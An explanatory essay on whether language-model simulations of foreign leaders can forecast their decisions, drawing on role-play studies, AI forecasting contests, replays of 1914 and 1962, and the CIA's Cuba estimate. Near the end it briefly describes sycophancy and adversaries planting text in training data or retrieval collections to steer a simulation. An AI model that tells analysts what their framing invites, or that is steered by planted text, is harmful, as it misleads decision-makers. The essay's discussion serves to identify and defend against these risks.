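*Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) used nine conflicts to test the common advice that people should predict an opponent's decisions by imagining the situation from the opponent's side. Naval postgraduate students who thought about how each party would see the situation were right 31% of the time, and second-year university students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices played the same roles and interacted with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

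### Why acting it out works better

The role players' advantage came from interacting with each other rather than from reading more about the parties. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, reports a test with two of the disputes. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions and asked them to discuss the situation from the decision-makers' point of view, then predict the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had seen no role descriptions.

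Armstrong explains that conflicts develop through a series of reactions, and each one adds uncertainty. To predict how the blockade ends, an analyst has to guess X's first move, the neighbour's reply, X's response to that reply, and so on. Role players only have to react to what the other side has just said. In a typical session, two pairs prepared for 20 minutes, then met across a table and negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time.

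Knowing one side from the inside is no substitute for simulating the negotiation. Armstrong was one of the editors negotiating a new contract with the publisher of an academic journal, and he confidently expected an agreement, but the talks failed. Only 12% of the people who later judged the case from a description predicted that outcome, while 42% of role-playing sessions ended without a deal.

Discussion within one side can also matter. Armstrong had groups play the board of a drug company after a government-appointed panel had unanimously advised taking its product off the market. Of 83 groups, 76% chose to keep selling the drug and fight the ban, as the real company did. Only 34% of people asked to predict the decision expected this. In another researcher's version, 39% of people who voted alone as imagined board members wanted to withdraw the drug, but no board that discussed it chose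 to. A simulation that leaves out a leader's cabinet could go wrong in the same way.

These studies give much less support for using detailed personas. The players were mostly students, and Armstrong found little evidence that they needed to resemble the people they represented. He was also unsure whether players should act as they would in that position or as they think the real person would. The students who played Iraq and Syria did well without imitating Saddam Hussein or Hafez al-Assad. Knowing the situation and the interests at stake seems to have been enough.

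Asking one simulated President X what he will do resembles role thinking, because one forecaster works out the whole confrontation alone. So does having one model choose for several governments in a single answer, as in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. A simulation in which separate models play X, X's ministers and the neighbour's leader, each responding to the others' moves, is closer to the method that worked.

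But language models may not get the same benefit. Students who role-play a negotiation bring their own pride, irritation and stubbornness, which may make the session more realistic. Two personas that run on one model share its tendencies, and Lamparth's simulated advisers rarely disagreed even when told to debate. Adding more participants may not help either. Since 1908, students at an American university have represented many of the states in mock conventions to predict presidential nominees. In the 12 contests for which opinion polls were available, the convention and the polls each predicted eight nominees correctly.

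A simulation with several actors also has to determine what happens when their moves conflict. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models on this with the board game Diplomacy, in which players write orders in secret and all the orders take effect at once. Given every player's orders, GPT-6 Sol predicted the exact result 40.5% of the time. Assuming that every order would be carried out as written was right 51.1% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 65.1% after training on the task. A program can calculate the result in Diplomacy because the rules are fixed, but no such rules exist for a real naval clash. If a moderator model misjudges one in a simulation, every later move will be based on the wrong outcome.

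### How good machine forecasters have become

Forecasting contests usually ask for probabilities, so they need a way to score them. Many use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that X will attack. If X attacks, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If X doesn't attack, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

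In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, which compares them with AI models, and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) by Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. In the second half of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up.

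Metaculus's own tests show the same trend. Its FutureEval contest compares bots, which are forecasting programs built on language models, with one another and with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals finished only slightly ahead of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August, with a team of ten professionals leading a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

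Bots have also moved up in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In spring 2026 the platform's own bot, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd out of 1,130 forecasters, but also 33rd among the 54 most active. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won the cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

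A forecaster's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of others on the same questions. Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. Market prices are hard to beat. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably did better. Where a prediction market covers a leader's decision, copying its price is another simple rule that a simulated leader has to beat.

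None of these results shows that personas work, because the systems forecast events directly. In Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), each major model forecasts every question using the same fixed prompt. Typical questions in the spring contest asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. A bot could answer the Tesla question from past deliveries and recent news, without playing the role of Elon Musk.

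If anything, these results make personas harder to justify. A model that can play President X can also estimate the chance that X will attack, and its estimate may be about as good as those of the best human forecasters. Using a persona is justified only if it improves on that estimate.

### Forecasting a leader without a persona

There are reasons to expect a direct forecast to be better than a simulation. Armstrong notes that people surveyed about their intentions may not know how they would decide, especially when circumstances change a great deal. They may also hide their intentions. A perfect imitation of X would have both faults. The real X, if asked about the blockade, might sincerely rule out negotiating and then negotiate a week later, and the imitation would do the same. A forecaster can treat X's statement as one piece of evidence and weigh it against the fuel reserves, the state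 of the navy and how often X has backed down.

Models are good at using people's statements to predict their decisions, at least in simple settings. Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann gave GPT-5 and human forecasters the messages players exchanged before three laboratory games, and asked them to predict the players' moves. GPT-5 consistently did better than the humans, who earned money for accuracy. Its predictions were especially good when the players' interests were aligned and both could send messages. Adversaries' messages are less reliable because their interests conflict.

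A persona could still help if it made the model notice something it would otherwise overlook, such as how strongly X feels about an old humiliation at sea. *Simulating the SPF* (2025), a presentation on imitating the economists in a long-running survey of professional forecasters, includes a simple equation that helps to show what a persona can and can't contribute:

outcome = f(x, z) + ε

Here x is the information everyone can observe, z is what is hard to observe or measure, such as private insight and intuition, and ε is unpredictable. For President X, x includes speeches and ship movements, and z includes what the admirals told the cabinet this morning. A persona written from public sources contains only x. It may lead the model to combine those facts better, which changes f, but it cannot supply z.

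No published study appears to have scored a simulated leader against a direct forecast from the same model. The Federal Reserve study came fairly close, but it compared its personas with simple rules and a program that used economic figures. When the personas voted directly, they did worse than a rule that repeated the last decision. *Simulating the SPF* gives a model personas of participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, along with the survey's past median forecasts and current data, and compares its forecasts with those in the real survey. Because these personas imitate forecasters, the comparison doesn't test whether a model can predict a leader's decisions. The past forecasts might also account for much of any success.

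The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give one model the same sources on the same day and ask it, in separate runs, what it would do as leader X and what X will do. In a third version, the model could simulate X and the neighbouring country's leader responding to each other. All three versions would have to produce probabilities for the same list of possible decisions before X acted.

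The main obstacle is the small number of decisions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, uses 1,417 questions, enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. No leader makes that many decisions worth predicting, so a study would have to combine many leaders. Fifty routine decisions by each of 20 leaders would give 1,000 questions. The result would show whether personas help in general, but not whether a particular simulation of Xi or Putin predicts him well.

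### Replaying the world wars

Some researchers test their simulations on history instead, where the outcomes are known. In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had language models play countries on the eve of the First World War, the Second World War and China's Warring States period. Each country had a profile that covered its leadership, armed forces, resources, history, main policies and public mood. In the 1914 version, every country reacted to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and then to the others' alliances, messages and declarations of war. To keep the models from recalling what happened, the researchers changed the countries' names and some minor facts.

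They ran each simulation seven times and compared the sixth round with the historical record. For declarations of war, they used the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = declarations on both lists ÷ declarations on either list

Suppose history has five declarations of war, the simulation has six, and four appear on both lists. There are seven different declarations, so the score is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. The score falls if the simulation misses a declaration or invents one. The researchers scored mobilisation in the same way and used a related measure to compare how countries grouped into alliances. These are the average scores for the First World War.

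| Model | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 55% | 92% |
| Claude 2 | 61% | 17% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 8% | 78% |

GPT-4's mobilisation score was only slightly better than guessing that every country would mobilise, and GPT-3.5's was worse. That guess scores 7 ÷ 8, or 88%, because in the historical record that the researchers used, seven of the eight countries mobilised and only the United States did not.

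A world war broke out in every run, whichever model was used, but these include runs in which GPT-3.5 had Britain declare war on France. A simulation that always ends in world war would match the outcome in 1914 but would also wrongly predict war in peaceful years. The researchers could have checked for this by running an earlier crisis that European governments settled without a general war, such as the 1911 dispute over Morocco.

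Another problem is that the answer key omits Britain's declaration of war on Germany, even though it covers events up to 4 August 1914, the day of the declaration. A run that included it would have lost points for a correct result. GPT-4 produced war between Britain and Germany in only one of seven runs, so it usually missed one of the most important decisions of the crisis, but the scoring did not count this as an error.

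In one of two checks on whether the models were relying on memorized history, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 108 examples from an invented past in which the war never happened. The model still produced a world war every time, which they took as a sign that the simulation might not depend on memorization. But 108 examples can hardly outweigh all the training data about 1914. GPT-3.5's simulated wars also made so little sense that they were a poor test of memorization.

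In a second, more revealing check, the researchers restored the real names and told the models to follow history. All three models then scored 97% on alliances, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored 43% without the names. The models could plainly reproduce the history, and only the disguise had prevented it. Even under a false name, a small island with a huge empire and the world's strongest navy may be recognisable.

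A low score does not rule out leakage. Even with the names restored, the models scored only 13% to 19% on declarations of war, because they listed declarations from the whole war rather than only its first weeks.

### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is a popular test because two leaders made the main decisions and historians have documented those decisions almost day by day. Because the crisis is so well documented, models have also been trained on a great deal of text about it.

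In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, Jansen and Pehlke (2025) had personas for the two sides of a crisis take turns proposing one to three actions, which produced a tree of ways the crisis could unfold. Another model then scored each ending for each side. The program worked backwards from the endings to find the path on which both sides made their best choice at every step. They ran this 60 times and compared each path with a four-step summary of the real crisis.

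| Step | What happened in 1962 | Label | Runs that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States blockaded Cuba | Escalate | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| 2 | The Soviet Union protested in public and negotiated in private | Signal | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| 3 | The two sides exchanged assurances | De-escalate | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| 4 | The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles | De-escalate | 43 of 43 (100%) |

Of the 60 paths, 56 counted as de-escalation, which Jansen and Pehlke describe as reliably reproducing how the crisis ended. But nearly half of the runs did not begin with an escalation, and a right ending reached by the wrong route is of doubtful use to anyone who wants to know what a leader will do next. With only four labels available (the fourth was "wait"), a random choice would match a quarter of the time. Many models also lean towards compromise, so they might settle any crisis peacefully,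 including one that ended in war.

In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) began with the request "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis" and kept adjusting their instructions in response to the results. A supervising model could also introduce a "correction event" if the simulation strayed from the planned story. The simulated crisis ended in a tense peace, but given these interventions, that is weak evidence that the simulated Kennedy and Khrushchev would have reached the same ending by themselves.

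The researchers compared the simulated decisions with the real ones using two automatic measures of similarity in meaning. They then reran the simulation with Kennedy as a consistent hardliner, and this time the two countries fought a limited armed conflict.

| Simulation | Outcome | Similarity judged by GPT-5 mini | Similarity judged by Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical Kennedy | Tense peace | 72.5 | 53.5 |
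| Hardline Kennedy | Limited armed conflict | 66.3 | 50.9 |

Changing peace to armed conflict in an account lowered its similarity scores by only about 6 points on one measure and 3 on the other. Two accounts of the same crisis mention the same ships, missiles, warnings and messages, so they will look similar even if the leaders make opposite choices. A simulation could therefore score 70 out of 100 for similarity and still get the most important decision wrong. Guo and colleagues call their system a research tool and "not a predictive engine".

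### Why a known outcome is weak evidence

A correct answer is evidence of skill only if a skilful simulation was more likely to give it than an unskilful one. Suppose a skilful simulation of Kennedy would reach a peaceful ending 95% of the time, and one that only reproduced the known history or defaulted to peace would do so 90% of the time. A peaceful ending then multiplies the odds that the simulation is skilful by only 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. Now suppose the test is a decision that a leader has not yet made. If a skilful simulation would get it right 60% of the time and an unskilful one 30%, one correct answer doubles the odds.

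Researchers who test machine forecasters on past events reduce leakage by restricting what the models can search. *FutureSim* (2026) replays world events day by day, and its search tool returns no news from after the simulated date. Liptay and colleagues give every model the same frozen collection of 15 million documents. These precautions keep the answer out of the search results, but the model may still have learned it in training. So the events must also be more recent than the training data, which rules out 1914 and 1962 for models trained on modern text.

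### What 300 attacks in 1,000 runs means

Suppose an analyst runs the blockade 1,000 times and the simulated President X attacks in 300 runs. The analyst can calculate how precisely this measures the model's behaviour. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate, is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0145

So the estimated rate at which this one model attacks, given this one prompt, is 30%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points and a 95% interval of 27% to 33%. The real X was not part of the sample, so the interval doesn't limit how far X's probability of attacking might be from 30%.

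The runs differ for reasons that have little to do with X. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a model forecast 15 events about 30 times each. The runs for each event had the same prompt and differed only because of the model's random word choices and web search results. The uncertainty about X comes from other things, such as whether the escort ships can sail and what the neighbour has promised its allies. If the prompt states that the ships are ready, they will be ready in all 1,000 runs.

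Armstrong did treat frequencies as probabilities, writing that if four out of five role-playing sessions ended in a strike, one would predict an 80% chance of a strike. With only five sessions, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so the figure is much less precise than one from 1,000 runs of a model. But his method had two advantages that Anadyr Horizon's repeated runs lack: each session used different people, and he could point to real disputes in which the method had done well.

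He also advised against relying on a single description of the situation. He suggested about ten sessions, half with one description and half with another, and more if the results differed. The same precaution makes sense for simulated leaders, because the persona's wording made a large difference in Hogan and Brennen's dove and hawk experiment. An analyst could have several people write the persona and scenario independently. If X attacks in 10% of runs with one version and 60% with another, reporting 30% with a margin of error of 1.5 points would be badly misleading.

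To turn the frequency of a simulated decision into a probability, the analyst needs a record of how earlier frequencies compared with what happened. Suppose simulated leaders attacked in about 30% of runs in each of 40 past crises, all more recent than the model's training data, and the real leaders attacked in 4 of them. This record suggests that a frequency of 30% corresponds to a probability of about 10%. Forecasters call this adjustment calibration, and it can make a biased simulation useful as long as the bias is fairly steady.

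The Brier score measures how much the correction improves the forecasts. If leaders attack in 10% of such crises, a forecaster who always says 30% will have an average score of 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13. A forecaster who uses only the base rate, without any simulation, will always say 10% and score 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

But a forecaster who always says 0% will score 0.10, almost as well, without ever warning of an attack. To justify its cost, a simulated leader would have to attack noticeably more often in crises where the real leader attacked than in those where the real leader did not.

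## Risks of planning against a simulated adversary

A wrong forecast does harm when a government acts on it. If planners expect a foreign leader to back down, they may send warships that provoke an attack. They may also stop looking for signs that the leader is preparing something else, and so take longer to notice their mistake. American officials made this mistake in 1962, when they relied on experts' predictions of how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would behave.

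### The missiles that analysts did not expect

In 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms deliveries to Cuba. On 19 September the US Intelligence Board, which represented the American intelligence agencies, approved an official estimate of Moscow's intentions. That estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. It considered whether Moscow might also install medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but judged a submarine base more likely. It said either would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would mean taking much greater risks than before.

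The estimate was largely right about Khrushchev's aim and wrong about how he would pursue it. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007), which reviews the estimate in the CIA's own journal, explains that Khrushchev did fear an American invasion of Cuba but calculated that missiles, once ready to fire, would stop the United States from acting.

The mistake affected policy mainly through aerial photography. On 10 September, nine days before the estimate, senior officials restricted flights over Cuba by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, because new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might shoot one down. They replaced one flight over the island with four safer ones, two that stayed offshore and two that crossed only small parts of central and eastern Cuba (Holland, 2005, *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*). The estimate supported the view behind these restrictions, though it did not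 cause them, and the CIA's acting director could not get them lifted.

Recognisable missile equipment reached western Cuba on 17 or 18 September. American officials did not learn of it until 15 October, the day after a U-2 photographed the area.

Even a correct judgement that missiles were unlikely would not have been enough to justify fewer reconnaissance flights. Suppose the chance of missiles was 5%, and finding them a month late would do 50 times as much harm as the extra flights were expected to do. The expected harm from skipping those flights would then be 0.05 × 50, or 2.5 times the expected harm from making them. The flights did carry a risk, since losing a U-2 could have strengthened calls for an invasion, but policymakers had to weigh that risk against both the chance of missiles and the harm of finding them late.

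### Sherman Kent's defence

Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA board responsible for such estimates, defended his analysts in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), a secret article that has since been declassified. He points out that they had no direct evidence of missiles. Observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in six months. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could relate to offensive weapons. Kent thought at most three of these should have raised the alarm, and none had arrived in time.

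Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed they knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent wrote that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He thought analysts could usually predict the decisions of leaders who are sane, well informed and constrained by advisers and national interests, but that they had no method for reliably predicting a dramatically wrong decision.

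This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Unlikely events sometimes happen after sound forecasts, and Kent says that hundreds of other estimates were correct. Smith identifies an assumption that nobody seems to have checked, which was that Moscow understood American anger about Castro. The analysts had in effect imagined a "Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who knew American opinion as well as they did.

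Intelligence officers use the term "mirror-imaging" for assuming that an adversary reasons as they would in the same position. Richards Heuer examined such errors in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the CIA published. *Cognitive traps for intelligence analysis*, a reference article from Internet-in-a-Box, describes an important variation, confusing real people with one's own information or images of them. A simulated leader makes that confusion easy because the simulation answers questions in the first person.

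Kent called seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of estimating, yet his analysts still assumed that Khrushchev understood the American mood as well as they did. A language model could easily produce the same error because it is trained on a vast amount of American writing. Its simulation of President X may reflect a far better understanding of Washington than the real X has.

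Smith recommends analysis of competing hypotheses, which compares each piece of evidence with every explanation. Analysts might have applied it to Cuba by 19 September.

| Evidence | Only defending Cuba | Nuclear missiles as well |
|---|---|---|
| Rising arms deliveries | Fits | Fits |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | Fits | Fits, since they could keep spy planes away |
| No confirmed sighting of nuclear missiles | Fits | Weak evidence against, since flights avoided much of Cuba |
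| Soviet caution in earlier crises | Fits | Strong evidence against, if Moscow expected a forceful American response |

Most of the case against missiles rested on the last row, which depended on the assumption nobody had checked. John McCone, the CIA's director, disagreed with his analysts. He had raised the possibility of missiles on 10 August, and later argued that Moscow knew it was behind in nuclear weapons and would try to catch up. He also thought the anti-aircraft missiles were there to block American reconnaissance.

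McCone was right about the decision, although Smith suggests that catching up was only a secondary motive for Khrushchev. Other officials thought McCone too hard-line, and he had weakened his case by proposing a fake provocation at the American base in Guantánamo Bay as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. He was also away on his honeymoon when the board approved the estimate.

### How people respond to machine advice

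Critics of military AI often worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, similar to the cadets in age and education.

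When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, cadets switched their answers to follow it an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups made the error of rejecting correct advice much more often. They did so in about 45% of all the trials in this part of the analysis, while cadets followed wrong advice in 4% and the public in 9%.

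Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the summary of a larger experiment, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real system for choosing targets. They also tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explaining its recommendations reduced their distrust and made them evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

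These experiments give little support to the idea that soldiers will do whatever a computer recommends. But the cadets could check the AI's advice against the picture, and an analyst questioning a simulated leader has nothing comparable to show what the real leader will decide. Checking also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

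The cadets also had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that answering first reduces over-reliance. The experiment may therefore underestimate the risk for an analyst who starts by asking the simulated leader and has no independent judgement to compare with the reply.

A little knowledge of AI does not necessarily make people more careful with its advice. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The results suggest that an introductory course could make analysts more trusting of AI before further experience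 makes them more careful, though the survey did not follow anyone through training.

### A convincing and agreeable adversary

A simulated president can present the same forecast as a table of probabilities, but with arguments for it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a language model's answers more credible, and that people under mental strain are especially likely to skip checking automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites a study of office work and similar tasks in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least.

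A conversation with a simulated leader could produce the same false confidence. British participants rated ChatGPT's imitations of public figures as more authentic than the real answers, and an analyst might similarly feel that they know the real leader after talking to a simulated one. The simulation's speed can also make careful checking harder. In the Arctic game, NATO officers disagreed over how to respond to the simulated Russia, and some participants told NSI that its quick replies kept them under constant pressure.

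Language models also tend to agree with their users too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. An article carried by Ubirata Online lists this among the failures that could be dangerous in national security, and warns that AI tools might reinforce intelligence analysts' biases. The wording of a question could be enough to change a simulated leader's decision. "A war would ruin you, so would you accept talks?" invites the model to choose talks, while "Looking weak would ruin you, so would you open fire?" invites it to choose force. The analyst could then mistake their own theory for a prediction of what the leader would do.

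Chang's models accepted flattering falsehoods after being assigned a favourable opinion of a leader, which is indirect evidence of this risk. Analysts can check for it by asking about the blockade both ways and comparing the answers.

### Shared models and planted text

If several offices consult the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. If three analysts each misjudge a leader's decision 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they all adopt the answer of one model that is wrong 30% of the time, all three will be wrong 30% of the time.

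Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, warn that shared suppliers and related models could cause such failures across ministries and even allied governments. They do not measure how common this is, and secrecy makes it hard to find out how many governments depend on the same models. Buying from several companies may only partly help, because different models can share a bias. Every model CSIS tested strongly preferred cooperation, particularly when advising the United States and Britain.

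An adversary might also plant text to mislead the simulation. X's government could publish thousands of articles portraying X as ready to fight for the strait, then wait for developers to collect them as training data. Much less text might mislead a simulation that uses retrieval, because a single false interview about a blockade could end up in the prompt if it entered the document collection. Using secret files instead offers limited protection, since a foreign intelligence service can feed false reports to spies it has discovered.

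Pozniak and Sania list manipulation of a model's outputs as a security risk in foreign policy, where adversaries are skilled, well funded and highly motivated. Waight's research suggests that governments that control their press may already influence models without targeting them, but it does not show that anyone has deliberately manipulated a simulation of a leader.

Builders can reduce the risk by recording where each passage came from and when it entered the collection. If removing a suspicious interview changes the simulated leader's decision, someone needs to verify the interview before the result is used.

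### When the real leader responds

A leader who learns about a simulation can act differently from what it predicts. Suppose a leader, X, can attack either of a neighbour's two ports, one in the north and one in the south, and the neighbour can defend only one. The simulated X attacks the north in 80% of runs, so the neighbour defends the north. If the real X discovers this, X will attack the south. If the ports are equally valuable, X's safest strategy is to choose at random, and then no simulation can predict the target better than a coin toss. Even if the simulation was accurate before X knew about it, the neighbour could not rely on it afterwards.

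At other times, a leader wants people to predict a decision. X may want the neighbour to believe that crossing a certain line will mean war, and could repeat the threat in speeches partly because simulations will use those speeches. If X is bluffing, the simulation will make the bluff more effective.

Leaders and their negotiators may also take advice from AI. Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's special representative for economic cooperation with foreign countries, said in November 2026 that AI helps Russia prepare for negotiations. According to APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), he described asking a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then how to make it better reflect Russia's position and address its concerns. APN could not tell whether he meant a Russian model, because he had recently mentioned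 discussing Russia with Grok, an American one.

Dmitriev was describing AI help with drafting, not a simulation of the other side. A persona built from his past statements would still leave out the AI's influence on his next proposal. If he uses a commercial model, foreign analysts could give it the same request and perhaps get a similar draft, which might make his opening position easier to predict. But they would not know which suggestions he rejected or what Putin told him to change.

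When both sides use AI, they may also judge each other differently. In a Carnegie Endowment study (2024), researchers used an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan to explore how an AI adviser might influence American decisions. They suggested that the effects could be greater if the United States knew that its adversaries had similar technology. In the blockade of X's port, for example, the neighbour might dismiss a sincere offer of talks, suspecting that a model had written it to gain time.

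### Human analysts and red teams have similar faults

Most of these dangers existed before language models, so a fair test compares simulated leaders with the people they would assist or replace. Kent's estimate went through at least eight stages of work and review and still missed the missiles. Kent believed that McCone could not have changed policy even if he had been in Washington, because the president's four leading experts on the Soviet Union would have opposed him. Even without language models, officials can defer to respected experts and agencies can make the same mistake.

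Human red teams can be just as misleading. Kent described an intelligence service that created an imitation Kremlin staff, including some former Communists. They soon produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems, but he thought no real Soviet leader would have taken those solutions seriously. The team knew the doctrine but not how particular leaders made decisions, and simulated leaders often have the same weakness.

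Ignoring a machine can be disastrous too. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew rejected that identification and shot the airliner down, killing 290 people.

An AI tool can be very good at planning one's own military operations and still be poor at predicting a foreign leader. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on a US Air Force experiment in which the best of several AI tools produced tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. That experiment tested planning for one's own forces, so it isn't evidence that the tools can predict a foreign leader's decisions.

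The comparison should also include the best human methods. In Green's eight disputes, students who acted out the opposing sides predicted decisions far better than game theorists did. If a simulated leader is more accurate than a single analyst but less accurate than this kind of role-play, an agency that has time to run the role-play should use it instead.

### Which safeguards work

Asking analysts to write down their own forecast before consulting the simulation takes little effort and has some of the best experimental support, since people rely less on AI advice when they have already made a decision. An analyst could record a 20% chance that X will attack, consult the simulation, and then explain any change. If the estimate rises to 50%, a colleague can ask which new fact justified the increase.

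Experiments on having an AI explain its answers have had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst can easily check a quotation from X's speech if it comes with a date and source, but not a paragraph about X's wounded pride.

NSI's simulated Russia also gave reasons, but they mostly described what a move would achieve rather than why the AI had chosen it. NSI recommends that the AI list the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected them. This would give reviewers more to examine, but a model can write a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the decision.

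An agency could also ask analysts to judge several forecasts without knowing which came from a simulated leader, an ordinary model or a colleague. The aircraft experiments suggest that labels matter. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Describing the adviser as human or AI made no significant difference. Hiding the labels would help an agency learn whether the simulated leader's arguments are any good, but analysts making a real decision should know how well each source has performed.

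Rival personas can show how much a forecast depends on one theory of the leader. Before the Cuban missile crisis, for example, one simulated Khrushchev might have been cautious above all, and another desperate to prevent an invasion of Cuba. If the second sent missiles and the first did not, analysts would have had a good reason to photograph western Cuba. Hogan and Brennen's dove and hawk personas show that models can produce such contrasts, but their experiment did not measure whether seeing both personas improves an analyst's forecast.

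Kent would probably have disliked this approach. He thought it was useless to tell policymakers that an adversary might do one thing or another, and that constant worst-case warnings would make them stop listening or panic. Smith replies that since at least the mid-1990s senior officials have increasingly wanted plausible alternatives, including unlikely ones with severe consequences. Giving each alternative a probability would answer much of Kent's objection.

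Those probabilities need to be backed by a record of scored predictions. Forecasting contests have already scored predictions on a large scale for AI systems that predict events directly. Scoring matters for simulated leaders because errors in the simulations can go unnoticed for a long time. War on the Rocks points out that military planning systems fail without obvious signs, and that the failure may appear only in the crisis they were meant to help with.

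Pozniak and Sania doubt that outcomes are a sufficient test, because the effects of a diplomatic decision may take years to appear and have many causes. They recommend dividing foreign-policy work into smaller tasks and checking each step. They also found very little research to build on, with only 12 relevant papers among the 79,954 records they screened. Their objection is stronger for questions such as whether a policy succeeded than for whether X will send a naval escort within 30 days, which has a clear answer a month later.

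An agency could also let analysts use simulated leaders to explore ideas but keep the simulations' answers out of finished estimates. Kent explained that senior staff could not read every report and had to trust the specialists who had already handled the material. A simulated leader's reply could pass through the same process and reach the president looking like an ordinary judgement about the real leader. Keeping the reply out of the estimate would not undo its influence on the first analyst to read it, which is another reason to record a forecast before running the simulation. If a simulation built up a good record, excluding it would waste useful evidence, so the estimate should then include its forecast alongside that record.
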